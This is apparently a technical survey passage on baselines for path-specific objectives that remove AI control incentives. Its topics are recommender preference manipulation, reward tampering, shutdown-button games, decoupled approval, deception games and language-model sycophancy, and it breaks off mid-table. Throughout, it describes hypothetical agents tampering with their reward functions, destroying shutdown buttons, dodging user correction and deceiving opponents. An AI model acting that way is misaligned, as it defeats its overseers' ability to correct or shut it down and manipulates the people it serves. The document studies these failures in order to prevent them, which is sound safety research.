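Natural shifts: the sum over steps of the average of R(θₜ), with θₜ as it would be if the system did nothing

The initial-reward objective keeps using the preferences the person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues warn that this can lock the person into those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what its user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it will encourage those habits, even if he would later have come to question them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind, in which case he will give the same answer.

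The natural-shifts objective evaluates the chatbot's actions by his preferences as they would have developed without the chatbot. If he would have come to question his habits anyway, his later view is taken into account. If he would never have done so without help, the chatbot's help is still evaluated by the preferences he would have had without it, so the chatbot has no reason to offer any. Carroll and colleagues consider this the objective's main drawback, since it provides no incentive to improve people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

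Both objectives can still lead an assistant to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and to remain one. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same result, because he would go on wanting to be a poet if the assistant did nothing. His change of heart doesn't help the assistant meet its objective, but the assistant's plan causes it. A better forecast or a more recent record of what he wants wouldn't prevent this failure of stability.

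### Earlier proposals in these terms

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older safety proposals already use one of these baselines. Most of these proposals concern reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In those cases, the delicate state is the agent's reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a number.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses two of these proposals in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function wrongly favours rocks. A user on the grid corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can avoid the user, or step on special squares that change its reward function.

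The simpler proposal, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent rates all future states with the reward function it has at step k. This is a fixed-state baseline that refreshes at every step. It removes the direct gain from tampering, since a new reward function wouldn't change the rating. But a new reward function would change the agent's later actions, which affect the states it is rating now. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always keep its present function has no such reason, so it lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

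If the delicate state also affects the agent's later choices, the designer has to freeze the transmitted value and also fix the policy that the agent assumes for later steps. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues see a use for both kinds of agent, depending on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

The other proposal, counterfactual reward, is a policy baseline. The agent predicts which reward function it would have if it had followed a fixed safe policy, then does whatever that function rewards in the real world. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the function, so it gathers diamonds. To make this prediction, the agent has to learn how the user updates the function, and the user has to behave the same way in the real and imagined worlds.

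The weakness of counterfactual reward is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose the agent starts stacking diamonds in front of a fire exit and the user changes the reward function to stop it. If the safe policy was to stay beside the user, an agent following it would never have blocked the exit and the user wouldn't have made the change, so the real change has no effect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest letting the user replace the whole updating process with one that always returns the current reward function, and designing the agent so that it has no reason to resist this.

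#### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends the counterfactual idea to any process by which an agent learns its reward function while it acts. The paper explains this with three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own goal. An agent told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on can still write in the envelope, but gains nothing by it. The first instruction amounts to a fixed-state baseline and the last to a policy baseline.

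In the general version, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability that depends on the complete history h of actions and observations. For each way the world might be, μ, and a default policy π̄, the designer calculates

P(R given μ) = Σₕ P(h given π̄, μ) × P(R given h)

The designer works out which histories the default policy would lead to in a given world and what the learning process would conclude from each. The agent's actions don't appear in the formula. The agent can learn from them which world it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right in that world. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

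They also show why it isn't enough for a transmitted value to be independent of the agent's action on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it will earn its reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the swap doesn't affect the average reward function. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To remove the control incentive, the transmitted value therefore has to be independent of the action in each possible world.

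The default policy strongly affects what such an agent learns. In another of their examples, an agent asks a parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and banking brings a higher reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", an ordinary agent picks its own career by choosing whom to ask. If the default policy is "ask the mother", the right career is banking, whichever parent the agent really asks, and if it is "ask the father", the right career is medicine. The formula works equally well with either default, so the designer has to decide whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to settle much in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to manipulation.

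#### Frozen models of a user

Carey and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues, propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, which applies the fixed-state baseline to people. Freezing the model of the user's original opinions keeps those opinions fixed, but the designer also needs a rule for predicting clicks from them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that designers commonly fit this rule to past user data, which can include people's reactions to earlier recommendations.

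Suppose in the old data, people with moderate opinions saw a run of angry posts, became angrier and clicked on 60% of them. If their opinions had stayed moderate, they would have clicked on only 20%. A rule that estimates clicks from people's starting opinions will predict 60%. The recommender then chooses angry posts as if it earned clicks by making people angry, even though its model of the user never changes.

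A causal graph of the recommender doesn't show this problem, because no arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the predicted clicks. The influence enters through the equation for predicted clicks, which would change if people reacted differently to posts. *Discovering Agents* therefore adds nodes for the equations. It argues that an ordinary incentive graph can be trusted only if no equation other than the agent's decision rule depends on another. Fitting the equation for predicted clicks to data in which each user sees only one post, as Carey and colleagues suggest, helps meet this condition.

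#### What the proposals assume

| Proposal | Transmitted value | Baseline | Assumed effect of the delicate state on the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function in force now | Fixed state, refreshed | None, except through the agent's actions |
| Counterfactual reward | The function the user would have set under a safe policy | Policy | None, except through the agent's actions |
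| Uninfluenceable learning by counterfactuals | What the learning process would have concluded under a default policy | Policy | None, except through the agent's actions |
| Frozen preference model | The user's opinions before the posts | Fixed state | Only on clicks |

The assumption in the first three rows is plausible for a reward function stored in a computer's memory, but it can fail even there. If other people or programs can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them it will cooperate. The assumption is much less plausible for a user's tastes, which affect where she goes, whom she talks to and whether she comes back.

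Farquhar and colleagues don't need it, because they put the transmitted value into every equation that uses the delicate state. A designer who applies one of the older methods to people should do the same. If narrow interests make users more loyal, for example, the calculation has to predict both loyalty and clicks from the baseline interests.

### Which default policy to trust

A default policy for a path-specific objective can be useless at the agent's task, because the designer only has to trust the policy's effect on the delicate state. For example, a recommender that shows dull items but doesn't change people's tastes is a better default than a popular one that does.

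**A random policy** doesn't require the designer to decide what the agent should do, and it stays the same while the agent trains. Farquhar and colleagues used one in their simulated recommender. But its effect depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the recommender example, a random choice among three actions narrowed interests one time in three, so the agent showed sensational items. If the designer splits the varied items into seven topics, there are nine actions and the chance falls to one in nine. That is below the 1/8 threshold, so the agent shows varied items, even though the split doesn't change what the program can do.

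Marklund and colleagues have a different reason for rejecting random actions as a reference: the effects of such actions depend on the environment. In the game Minecraft, a player who acts at random barely affects the world, so the result is close to having no agent at all. In other environments, random actions could do great damage.

**The system already in use** is a reasonable default for someone deciding whether to replace it. Its operator also has records of how people's tastes change under it and may be able to forecast those changes without a simulator. But this choice treats the old system's influence as normal for the new agent, including any narrowing of people's interests. A designer who uses this default should keep to one fixed version. Otherwise each new release becomes the default for the next, and small changes in people's tastes add up.

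**Always deferring to a human** is a reference that Marklund and colleagues take from a 2021 post by Vanessa Kosoy. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can let a human decide at every step, and the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always does. A path-specific objective would instead need the delicate state that results from the human's decisions. This default is attractive where doing nothing is dangerous. A driverless taxi that hands over to a competent driver doesn't crash, so its objective would assume that passengers are as calm as they are with an ordinary driver.

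Deferring to a human works less well when the delicate state is that person's own. A user who picks her own posts after a year with a recommender may pick what she has learned to like from it. An editor could choose for her, but editors have their own aims and sometimes prefer sensational stories too. The designer also needs to know what the human would do, and nobody can ask an editor about millions of choices a day. Deferring is therefore most useful for slow, important decisions with good records of human practice, such as medical treatment. For a recommender, people who have never used it are probably a better source for the baseline.

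### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how many steps ahead the agent plans. Find the best action at each plausible value of the delicate state, and note where the best action changes. If it never changes, use a recorded value.
2. Measure how far the delicate state moves over that many steps in people whom the agent has not influenced. If it doesn't cross a point where the best action changes, a recorded value is still good enough. In the guitar example, it would do for a plan of three steps but not for one of ten.
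3. If the state does cross such a point, find out whether its movement depends on what the default policy does. If it moves in much the same way under every default that seems reasonable, fit a forecast and test it on people whose data played no part in the fitting.
4. If the movement does depend on the default, name a policy and simulate it. Test the simulator against records from a policy that somebody has really run, and prefer a default close to that one.
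5. Trace where the data came from. Remove people's reactions to the agent's own actions from the records, the forecast or the simulator.
6. Compare the agent's choices under the chosen method with its choices under a simpler one. If they agree, use the simpler method. If they don't, examine the cases where they differ before deploying the agent.
7. Set a date for renewing the recorded value, the forecast or the simulator, and say who may do it. Use people the agent hasn't influenced for the update where possible, so that its past effects don't become part of the baseline.

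## Using the agent's own policy as the baseline

An agent might never follow its default policy, so the transmitted values can be far from what happens. Suppose an agent has a shutdown button, and its default policy is to act at random. If people would never press the button on a machine that acts at random, the objective is calculated as if nobody will press it. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* points out that the agent then has no reason to check the button.

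The designer can avoid this mismatch by using the agent's own policy as the baseline. The transmitted value then has the same distribution as the delicate state does in reality. But this makes the objective refer to itself, because the best policy depends on the transmitted values, which depend on the policy.

### Taylor's rule

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Jessica Taylor (2016) developed an idea of Chris Olah's into a rule for such cases. Let B be the blocked variable, C the outcome and U(C) its utility. The rule uses two separate draws of the agent's action. The first, A, comes from a distribution d and affects only B. The second, A′, comes from a distribution d′ and affects everything else. The score of d′ against the baseline d is

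v(d′ given d) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ p(B given do(A)) and C ~ p(C given do(A′), do(B))

where "do" marks an intervention. A distribution d is optimal if no other distribution scores higher than d does when d is the baseline. In other words, the agent does as well as it can while the blocked variable keeps the distribution that the agent's own behaviour gives it. The agent has no control incentive on B, because the action that the rule scores has no effect on B.

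It matters that the rule sets B by intervention. *A brief note* considers a variant that fixes the probabilities of B in advance and then conditions on B as if it were evidence. A later comment shows how an agent could exploit this. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. If nobody has pressed the button, the ticket must have won. So if the probability of an unpressed button is fixed at one half, the ticket seems to have at least a one-half chance of winning. The trick fails under Taylor's rule because setting the button from outside doesn't change who wins the lottery.

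### Four actions and a shutdown button

Taylor illustrates the rule with a game in which an agent has four possible actions. Its utility depends on the action and on whether the button ends up pressed:

| Action | Resulting state of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
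| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal, because each leaves the button in a state where another action would score more. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, the button is always pressed, and shutting down at once would score more. If it always shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would score more. Destroying the button also leaves it unpressed, and making ten paperclips would score more than 9. Pressing the button scores 5, but shutting down at once with the button already pressed would score 10.

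The solution is therefore a mixture. If p is the probability of a pressed button, the scores are

Shut down at once: 10p

Press the button: 5p

Make 10 paperclips: 10(1 − p)

Destroy the button: 9(1 − p)

Pressing the button never scores more than shutting down at once, and destroying it never scores more than making ten paperclips. The two remaining actions score the same when 10p = 10(1 − p), so p = 1/2. If the agent mixes only these two, the button is pressed exactly when the agent makes paperclips, so the agent must choose each action half the time.

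Both actions then score 5, but the agent's actual utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed when the agent shuts down and pressed when the agent makes paperclips. The rule removes the incentive to press or destroy the button, but the resulting agent always does the wrong thing for the button's final state.

### Why a solution always exists

Economists faced a similar problem with public forecasts, which can change the events they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast can still come true after publication. In a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

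In the button game, the horizontal axis is the probability of a press that the agent assumes, and the vertical axis is the probability that its best response produces. If the assumed probability is below one half, the agent makes paperclips, which produces a press probability of 1. If it is above one half, the agent shuts down, which produces a probability of 0. At one half, both actions are equally good, so any mixture of them is a best response. These mixtures form a vertical line that joins the two parts of the curve and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

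For more than two actions, Taylor relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows for such vertical lines. It applies because any mixture of best actions is also a best response, and because the best responses have no gaps as the baseline changes. The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there may be several. Taylor notes that we can find one with a program for finding Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own.

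### The ten-step game

Taylor then extends the game to ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button or shut down for good. A human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, and the agent can see this. If nobody ever presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. Otherwise, it is the number of steps for which the agent is shut down.

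Taylor's proposed solution is odd. Half the time the agent makes seven paperclips and then shuts down, just before the human would press the button. The other half it makes eight, and the human presses it. If the chance of a press is one half whatever the agent does, an agent that makes n paperclips and then stops scores

½n + ½(10 − n) = 5

The score is the same for every n, so Taylor also considers a policy optimal if it makes seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half, even though such a policy makes paperclips after the human has pressed the button.

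But the agent can do better by watching the button. It can make eight paperclips, then shut down if it sees a press, and otherwise make two more. This policy scores 2 with a press and 10 without one, an average of 6. The proposed policies are therefore not optimal for an agent that can respond to what it sees.

Let p be the probability of a press after step eight. This watchful policy then scores 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p, and shutting down at once scores 10p. The two scores are equal at p = 5/9, where each is about 5.6 and every other policy scores less. The human presses the button exactly when the agent follows the watchful policy, so the solution is to follow it with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9. The agent's real utility averages only 10/9, because the watchful policy earns 2 and shutting down earns nothing.

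### Three solutions for the recommender

In the button game, the blocked variable works against whatever the agent does. A recommender's effect on its users works the other way, since people shown sensational items come to prefer them. In the earlier example, varied items score 5 − 3p and sensational items score 4 + 5p when the user's interests are narrow with probability p. With the program's own policy as the baseline, p is the probability that it shows sensational items. Taylor's rule then has three solutions:

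| Policy | Value of p | Score of varied items | Score of sensational items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always varied | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Always sensational | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sensational with probability 1/8, otherwise varied | 1/8 | 4.625 | 4.625 |

The mixed solution won't last in practice. If the share of sensational items rises slightly above 1/8, they score higher and their share keeps growing. If it falls slightly below 1/8, varied items take over.

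Suppose the operator retrains the program every week, and each time the policy moves a fifth of the way towards whichever choice scores higher. A program that starts with 10% sensational items shows 8% after one week, 6.4% after two and eventually almost none. One that starts with 15% shows 32% after one week, 46% after two, 56% after three and eventually almost only sensational items. This kind of baseline can therefore preserve whichever tendency the system starts with. A program trained to imitate an old recommender that mostly showed sensational items will keep showing them, even though it has no incentive to narrow anyone's interests.

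Research on performative prediction, the counterpart of performative reinforcement learning for prediction models, reaches similar conclusions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model give no reason to change it. They also distinguish between performing well by learning to fit the present data and performing well by steering people towards data that are easier to fit. Taylor's rule removes the incentive to steer, but the program still learns from people its policy has already influenced.

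Stability alone is therefore a weak reason to accept a policy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that there can be several stable models and that a stable one need not be the best. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the only stable model is the worst of all. Retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and if further conditions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out, also hold. This guarantee does not cover the recommender, because its best choice jumps from varied to sensational items at p = 1/8.

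A designer using this baseline should first find all the solutions, then start training close to the preferred one. The starting policy then determines the result, so it needs as much justification as a separate default policy would.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, also draw two actions from the same policy. They want to stop an agent from tampering with the feedback that trains it. As in MONA, this feedback is an overseer's approval. Each training step has four parts:

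1. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it.
2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. The overseer gives feedback on the query, which the first action may have corrupted.
4. The training algorithm makes the query more or less likely according to this feedback.

Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, but with a separate sample.

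In a simple case from the paper, the overseer gives the desired action an approval of 1 and the tampering action 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives. If the agent got feedback on the action it took, it would receive 10 for tampering and only 1 for the desired action. Suppose instead that the agent queries the overseer about a separately chosen action, and that its policy tampers with probability q. The average feedback is then 1 + 10q for queries about the desired action and 10q for queries about tampering, so the desired action gets 1 more for every value of q.

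The general proof uses the same idea. Write δ(k) for the true approval of query k, c for the corruption and g(k) for the change in the policy's settings that makes k more likely. Because c depends only on the action taken and k is an independent draw,

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely. The average of g(k) is therefore zero, and the corruption cancels on average.

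This proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. In this additive case, every baseline ranks the actions in the same order, so using the agent's own policy as the baseline doesn't create several solutions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the feedback only on queries about that action.

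The recommender has this problem. Suppose the program draws from its policy twice, first to choose the kind of item it shows a user and then to choose the kind it asks her to rate. If her ratings match the rewards in the earlier example, varied items average 5 − 3p and sensational items average 4 + 5p. These are the same scores as before, so decoupling leaves the threshold at 1/8 and the program can still settle on sensational items.

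Independence can also be lost during training. As the policy changes, one that often tampers also often generates queries about tampering. These queries then tend to coincide with corrupted feedback, even though the two draws are independent at each step. One of the paper's two algorithms, based on Q-learning, therefore needs a correction that makes smaller updates for queries the policy generates more often. Uesato and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm 100 times on the simple case, with random starting values. With the correction, the agent favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without it, the agent did so in only 15 runs, and the starting values determined which action it favoured. With feedback on the action taken, the agent did so in none of the runs.

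They also tested decoupling in a 3D world where an agent collects apples and can alter its feedback by moving blocks that record it:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use policy gradients, the method in the proof above. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, which gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from it.

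Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that the experiments undo any tampering at the end of each episode. Outside such experiments, an agent might permanently rewrite its own reward function while trying out actions, and not reinforcing the rewrite afterwards wouldn't undo it.

### Information the agent ought to use

Drawing the blocked variable separately has a drawback, which readers of Taylor's post illustrated with a coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. A human then presses a button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 with the button pressed, a staple is worth 2 with it unpressed, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5.

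Under Taylor's rule, the button has an even chance of being pressed whatever the coin shows. If the agent scores whole policies in advance, the results are

Always a paperclip: ½ × 3 = 1.5

Always a staple: ½ × 2 = 1

Follow the coin: ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25

The agent therefore always makes paperclips. It ignores the coin because the coin matters only through the button, even though the agent can't affect either of them. For the same reason, it would keep working if it saw people reaching for its shutdown button, although the designer might want it to start shutting down safely. A later design, *a shutdown problem proposal*, also sets the button by intervention and has a similar weakness. Its agent acts as though nothing could cause anyone to press the button.

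One reply, in the comments on *A brief note*, is to update at every step. The agent uses everything it has done and seen so far to estimate the chance of a press, and treats only its next choice as having no effect on the button. It would then follow the coin, and it would start watching the button once it had done something that might make people press it. Another comment objects that such an agent isn't reflectively stable, meaning it may want to change how it will make decisions later. Before the toss, it scores following the coin at 1.25 and always making paperclips at 1.5, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to stop itself from using the coin, much as the delivery robot would accept a loss to lock itself out of the paint store.

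A designer with a simulator can partly solve the problem by using the same coin toss in the baseline run and the candidate run, and drawing only the agent's own random choices separately. Following the coin then scores 2.5 both before and after the toss, so the agent has no reason to ignore it. This doesn't help with signs that the agent itself causes. If a person reaches for the button because the agent has just made its eighth paperclip, the agent may have shut down at once in the baseline run, and nobody reached for the button.

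## Testing baselines in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried out path-specific objectives in a small world with an agent, an ice-cream cone and a person standing on a path by a river. The agent has to reach the cone before it melts. It has three actions, whose results depend on where the person is, which is the delicate state:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
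| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent has a fixed-state baseline in which the person is still on the path. Under that baseline, the short way scores 0, so the agent takes the long way and earns only 1, as intended. To compare the agents by what a designer would want, Farquhar and colleagues subtract 11 for barging, a penalty hidden from both agents. The ordinary agent then scores −1 and the path-specific agent 1.

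The researchers then made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident, and once the person was in the river, it took the short way. Its average return rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Each accident adds 9 to the return and incurs a penalty of 11, so accidents happened in about one run in 20, judging by either figure.

The agent can adapt like this only if its designer resets the baseline at each decision. With a value recorded at the start, it would keep assuming that the person was on the path and take the long way even when the short way was open, averaging about 0.5 after the penalty. But resetting the baseline also lets the agent keep the gains from its own accidents. An operator who compared versions by their ordinary return would prefer the clumsy agent, which gets 1.43, to the careful one, which gets 1. If operators repeatedly chose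 versions this way, they could select for accidents even though no agent had an incentive to cause them.

The good result also depends on a baseline in which the person stays put. Suppose the default were a random action, so that the person would be in the river at the next step one time in three. The agent could wait one step, then take the short way if it was open and the long way if not. This plan scores ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 1 = 4, which beats taking the long way at once. The agent can wait either by trying the blocked short way or by barging. Both score the same under its objective because the effect on the person doesn't count, so the agent has no incentive to barge but may do so anyway.

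In some environments, an experiment can't distinguish between baselines. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests a path-specific objective in two games. In the first, a player who is either strong or weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for the action that suits its type, which for a weak player is retreating. An ordinary agent defends even when it is weak, to deceive the opponent. When the path through the opponent's decision is blocked, the agent has only the reward of 1 to pursue, so it acts honestly.

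In the second game, the agent sends a signal about a number it knows, and its reward depends only on how the opponent then bets. Blocking the path left the agent with nothing to learn. A rival method, which rejected deceptive policies during training, found the best honest policy in both games. The rewards in both games are additive in the sense described earlier, so every baseline would have given the same results. The games therefore test whether blocking a path prevents deception and how much it hurts performance, but they can't show whether one baseline is better than another.

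### A simulated news recommender

A larger test uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). They worried that a recommender can become more accurate by making its users easier to predict.

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. The loyalty of each user type determines how often such users turn up, and their interests determine what they click on. When the program shows a user an article, the loyalty of that user's type changes in proportion to their interest in the article. Their interest in the article's topic always grows by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales their interests to keep the overall size constant.

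Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click, so on its own it doesn't plan ahead. The incentive to change users comes from a second level of training, in which twenty recommenders run side by side, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, selection raised accuracy sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

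Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the score they used to choose which recommenders to copy. Depending on the baseline, they calculated this score using the users' starting interests (fixed state), the growing preference for a favourite topic described earlier (state) or the interests that uniformly random recommendations would produce (policy).

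The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

The small differences in this simulation are a good reason to use the baseline that takes the least work here, a recorded value, but they don't show that baselines are interchangeable elsewhere. The score is used only to choose which of 20 recommenders to copy, so two baselines that rank them in nearly the same order will have nearly the same effect. A baseline can do much more harm where a small error in it changes the agent's choice, as at the 1/8 threshold in the earlier recommender. The researchers also didn't test an existing recommender as the default policy,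 though this is the default a company is most likely to have.

Less drift doesn't necessarily mean a better baseline, because a path-specific objective isn't meant to preserve people's interests. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't score the users' final interests as good or bad because, as they admit, designers don't really know which changes would be desirable.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, called context swapping. Each recommender moves to another copy of the users at every step, so any benefit from changing its current users goes to the next recommender.

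They first tried this in two very simple tests. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it ½ now and raises its next reward by 1. The designer wants an agent that considers only the present, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary learning algorithms passed, but agents trained in large populations, where the best replaced the worst, often cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without this selection. In the worst case, with ten agents and replacement at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

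The method failed in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues saw no clear effect on drift when they combined it with population training. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, it slowed learning at first, so interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate and interests drifted more, so a tester who stopped early would have reported a success.

Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted policy baseline with two defects. The copies of the users diverge, and nobody resets them to match the start of each new decision. Each recommender also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The prisoner's dilemma didn't reveal the first defect because its copies can differ only in the last move.

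### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a recommender that picked articles at random and never learned. It had no incentives, yet its users' interests still drifted, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. The delicate state is therefore not stable, meaning that effects not aimed at it can still change it for the worse. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows each user the same topics more often.

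A version with two topics shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a user's interest in each topic starts at 0.71 on the simulation's scale. If the program shows her only the first topic 500 times, her interest in the second falls to about 0.18. If it alternates, both stay at about 0.71. A program that merely predicts clicks well will favour one topic as soon as she slightly prefers it.

For a user who starts out interested only in the first topic, random articles instead gradually even out the two interests. The researchers measured drift as the cosine distance between the starting and current interests, which doesn't distinguish broadening from narrowing, so a tester should report the direction of the change as well as its size.

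Farquhar and colleagues compare stability to a computer safeguard that makes people type a full command before deleting their work. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete it. Removing an agent's control incentive is most useful for states like this, which withstand accidents but not deliberate attack. One bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but no set of tests can cover every way an agent might behave. The researchers think stability is plausible for a reward function in an isolated computer, and for political preferences, which already face pressure from many directions. The political example is less convincing if a recommender pushes someone in the same direction every day.

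### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Control Incentives* that an agent can also systematically influence a variable without an incentive to do so. Their example is a program that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns more when the players buy expensive items. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon tends to overrate that weapon. To remove the program's incentive to exploit this, the designer has it predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

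Suppose the program can choose an opponent with a plain sword or one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. The original ranking rates the two swords equally, so the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper one after either match, and it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Now replace the flashy sword with an expensive mace, again no better than the plain sword. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player something about how to use one. The program has to predict what someone would buy who had learned about maces but kept the original ranking, and its data contain no such person. Two rules fit the data equally well:

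1. Players buy the mace if they overrate it.
2. Players buy the mace if they have learned how to use it.

Blocking the path works under the first rule. Under the second, the program predicts a sale and chooses the mace, just as an ordinary agent would. Even if a few such people exist, they may be unusual, like the artist Armstrong and Gorman imagine, who ignores the weapons' strength and buys the mace for its looks. The artist's behaviour then determines how the program treats everyone.

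The researchers who had defined control incentives replied under the post, agreeing that an agent without one can still influence a variable as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a question of stability and leave such side effects to future work. For example, the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that radicalise them.

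Their answer covers cases where the agent's predictions are right and the harm is a by-product. In the mace example, the prediction may be wrong because the data can't separate the player's ranking from their skill. The designer needs data in which ranking and skill vary separately, perhaps from players who learned to use the mace in a tutorial. A comment on the post suggests blocking the path through skill as well, but warns that each further blocked path leaves the program less able to raise purchases, until the designer might as well choose opponents at random.

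### Language models under pressure

A language model should change its answer when a user offers evidence, but not when the user merely insists. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to block the path from pressure to the answer while leaving the path from evidence open. Their baseline is the same model's response to the same prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in.

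In small open models, they first found a few late layers whose internal activity carries the chosen answer. For each question, they run the model on the prompt without pressure and record this activity, which is the transmitted value. They then run it on the full prompt and overwrite the activity in those layers with the recorded values. This method, which they call a clamp, requires no training.

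In their main test, each question concerns a hidden fact with two possible values and gives clues of stated strength, so the researchers can calculate the correct probability. A user then disagrees with the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same disagreement counts as evidence if the question describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it describes the user as no better than chance. "Resists" in the table below is the share of pressured cases in which the model keeps its original answer. "Updates" is the share of cases with new evidence in which it moves to the answer the evidence supports.

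| Method | Resists | Updates | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Pushing activity in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 | 40 |
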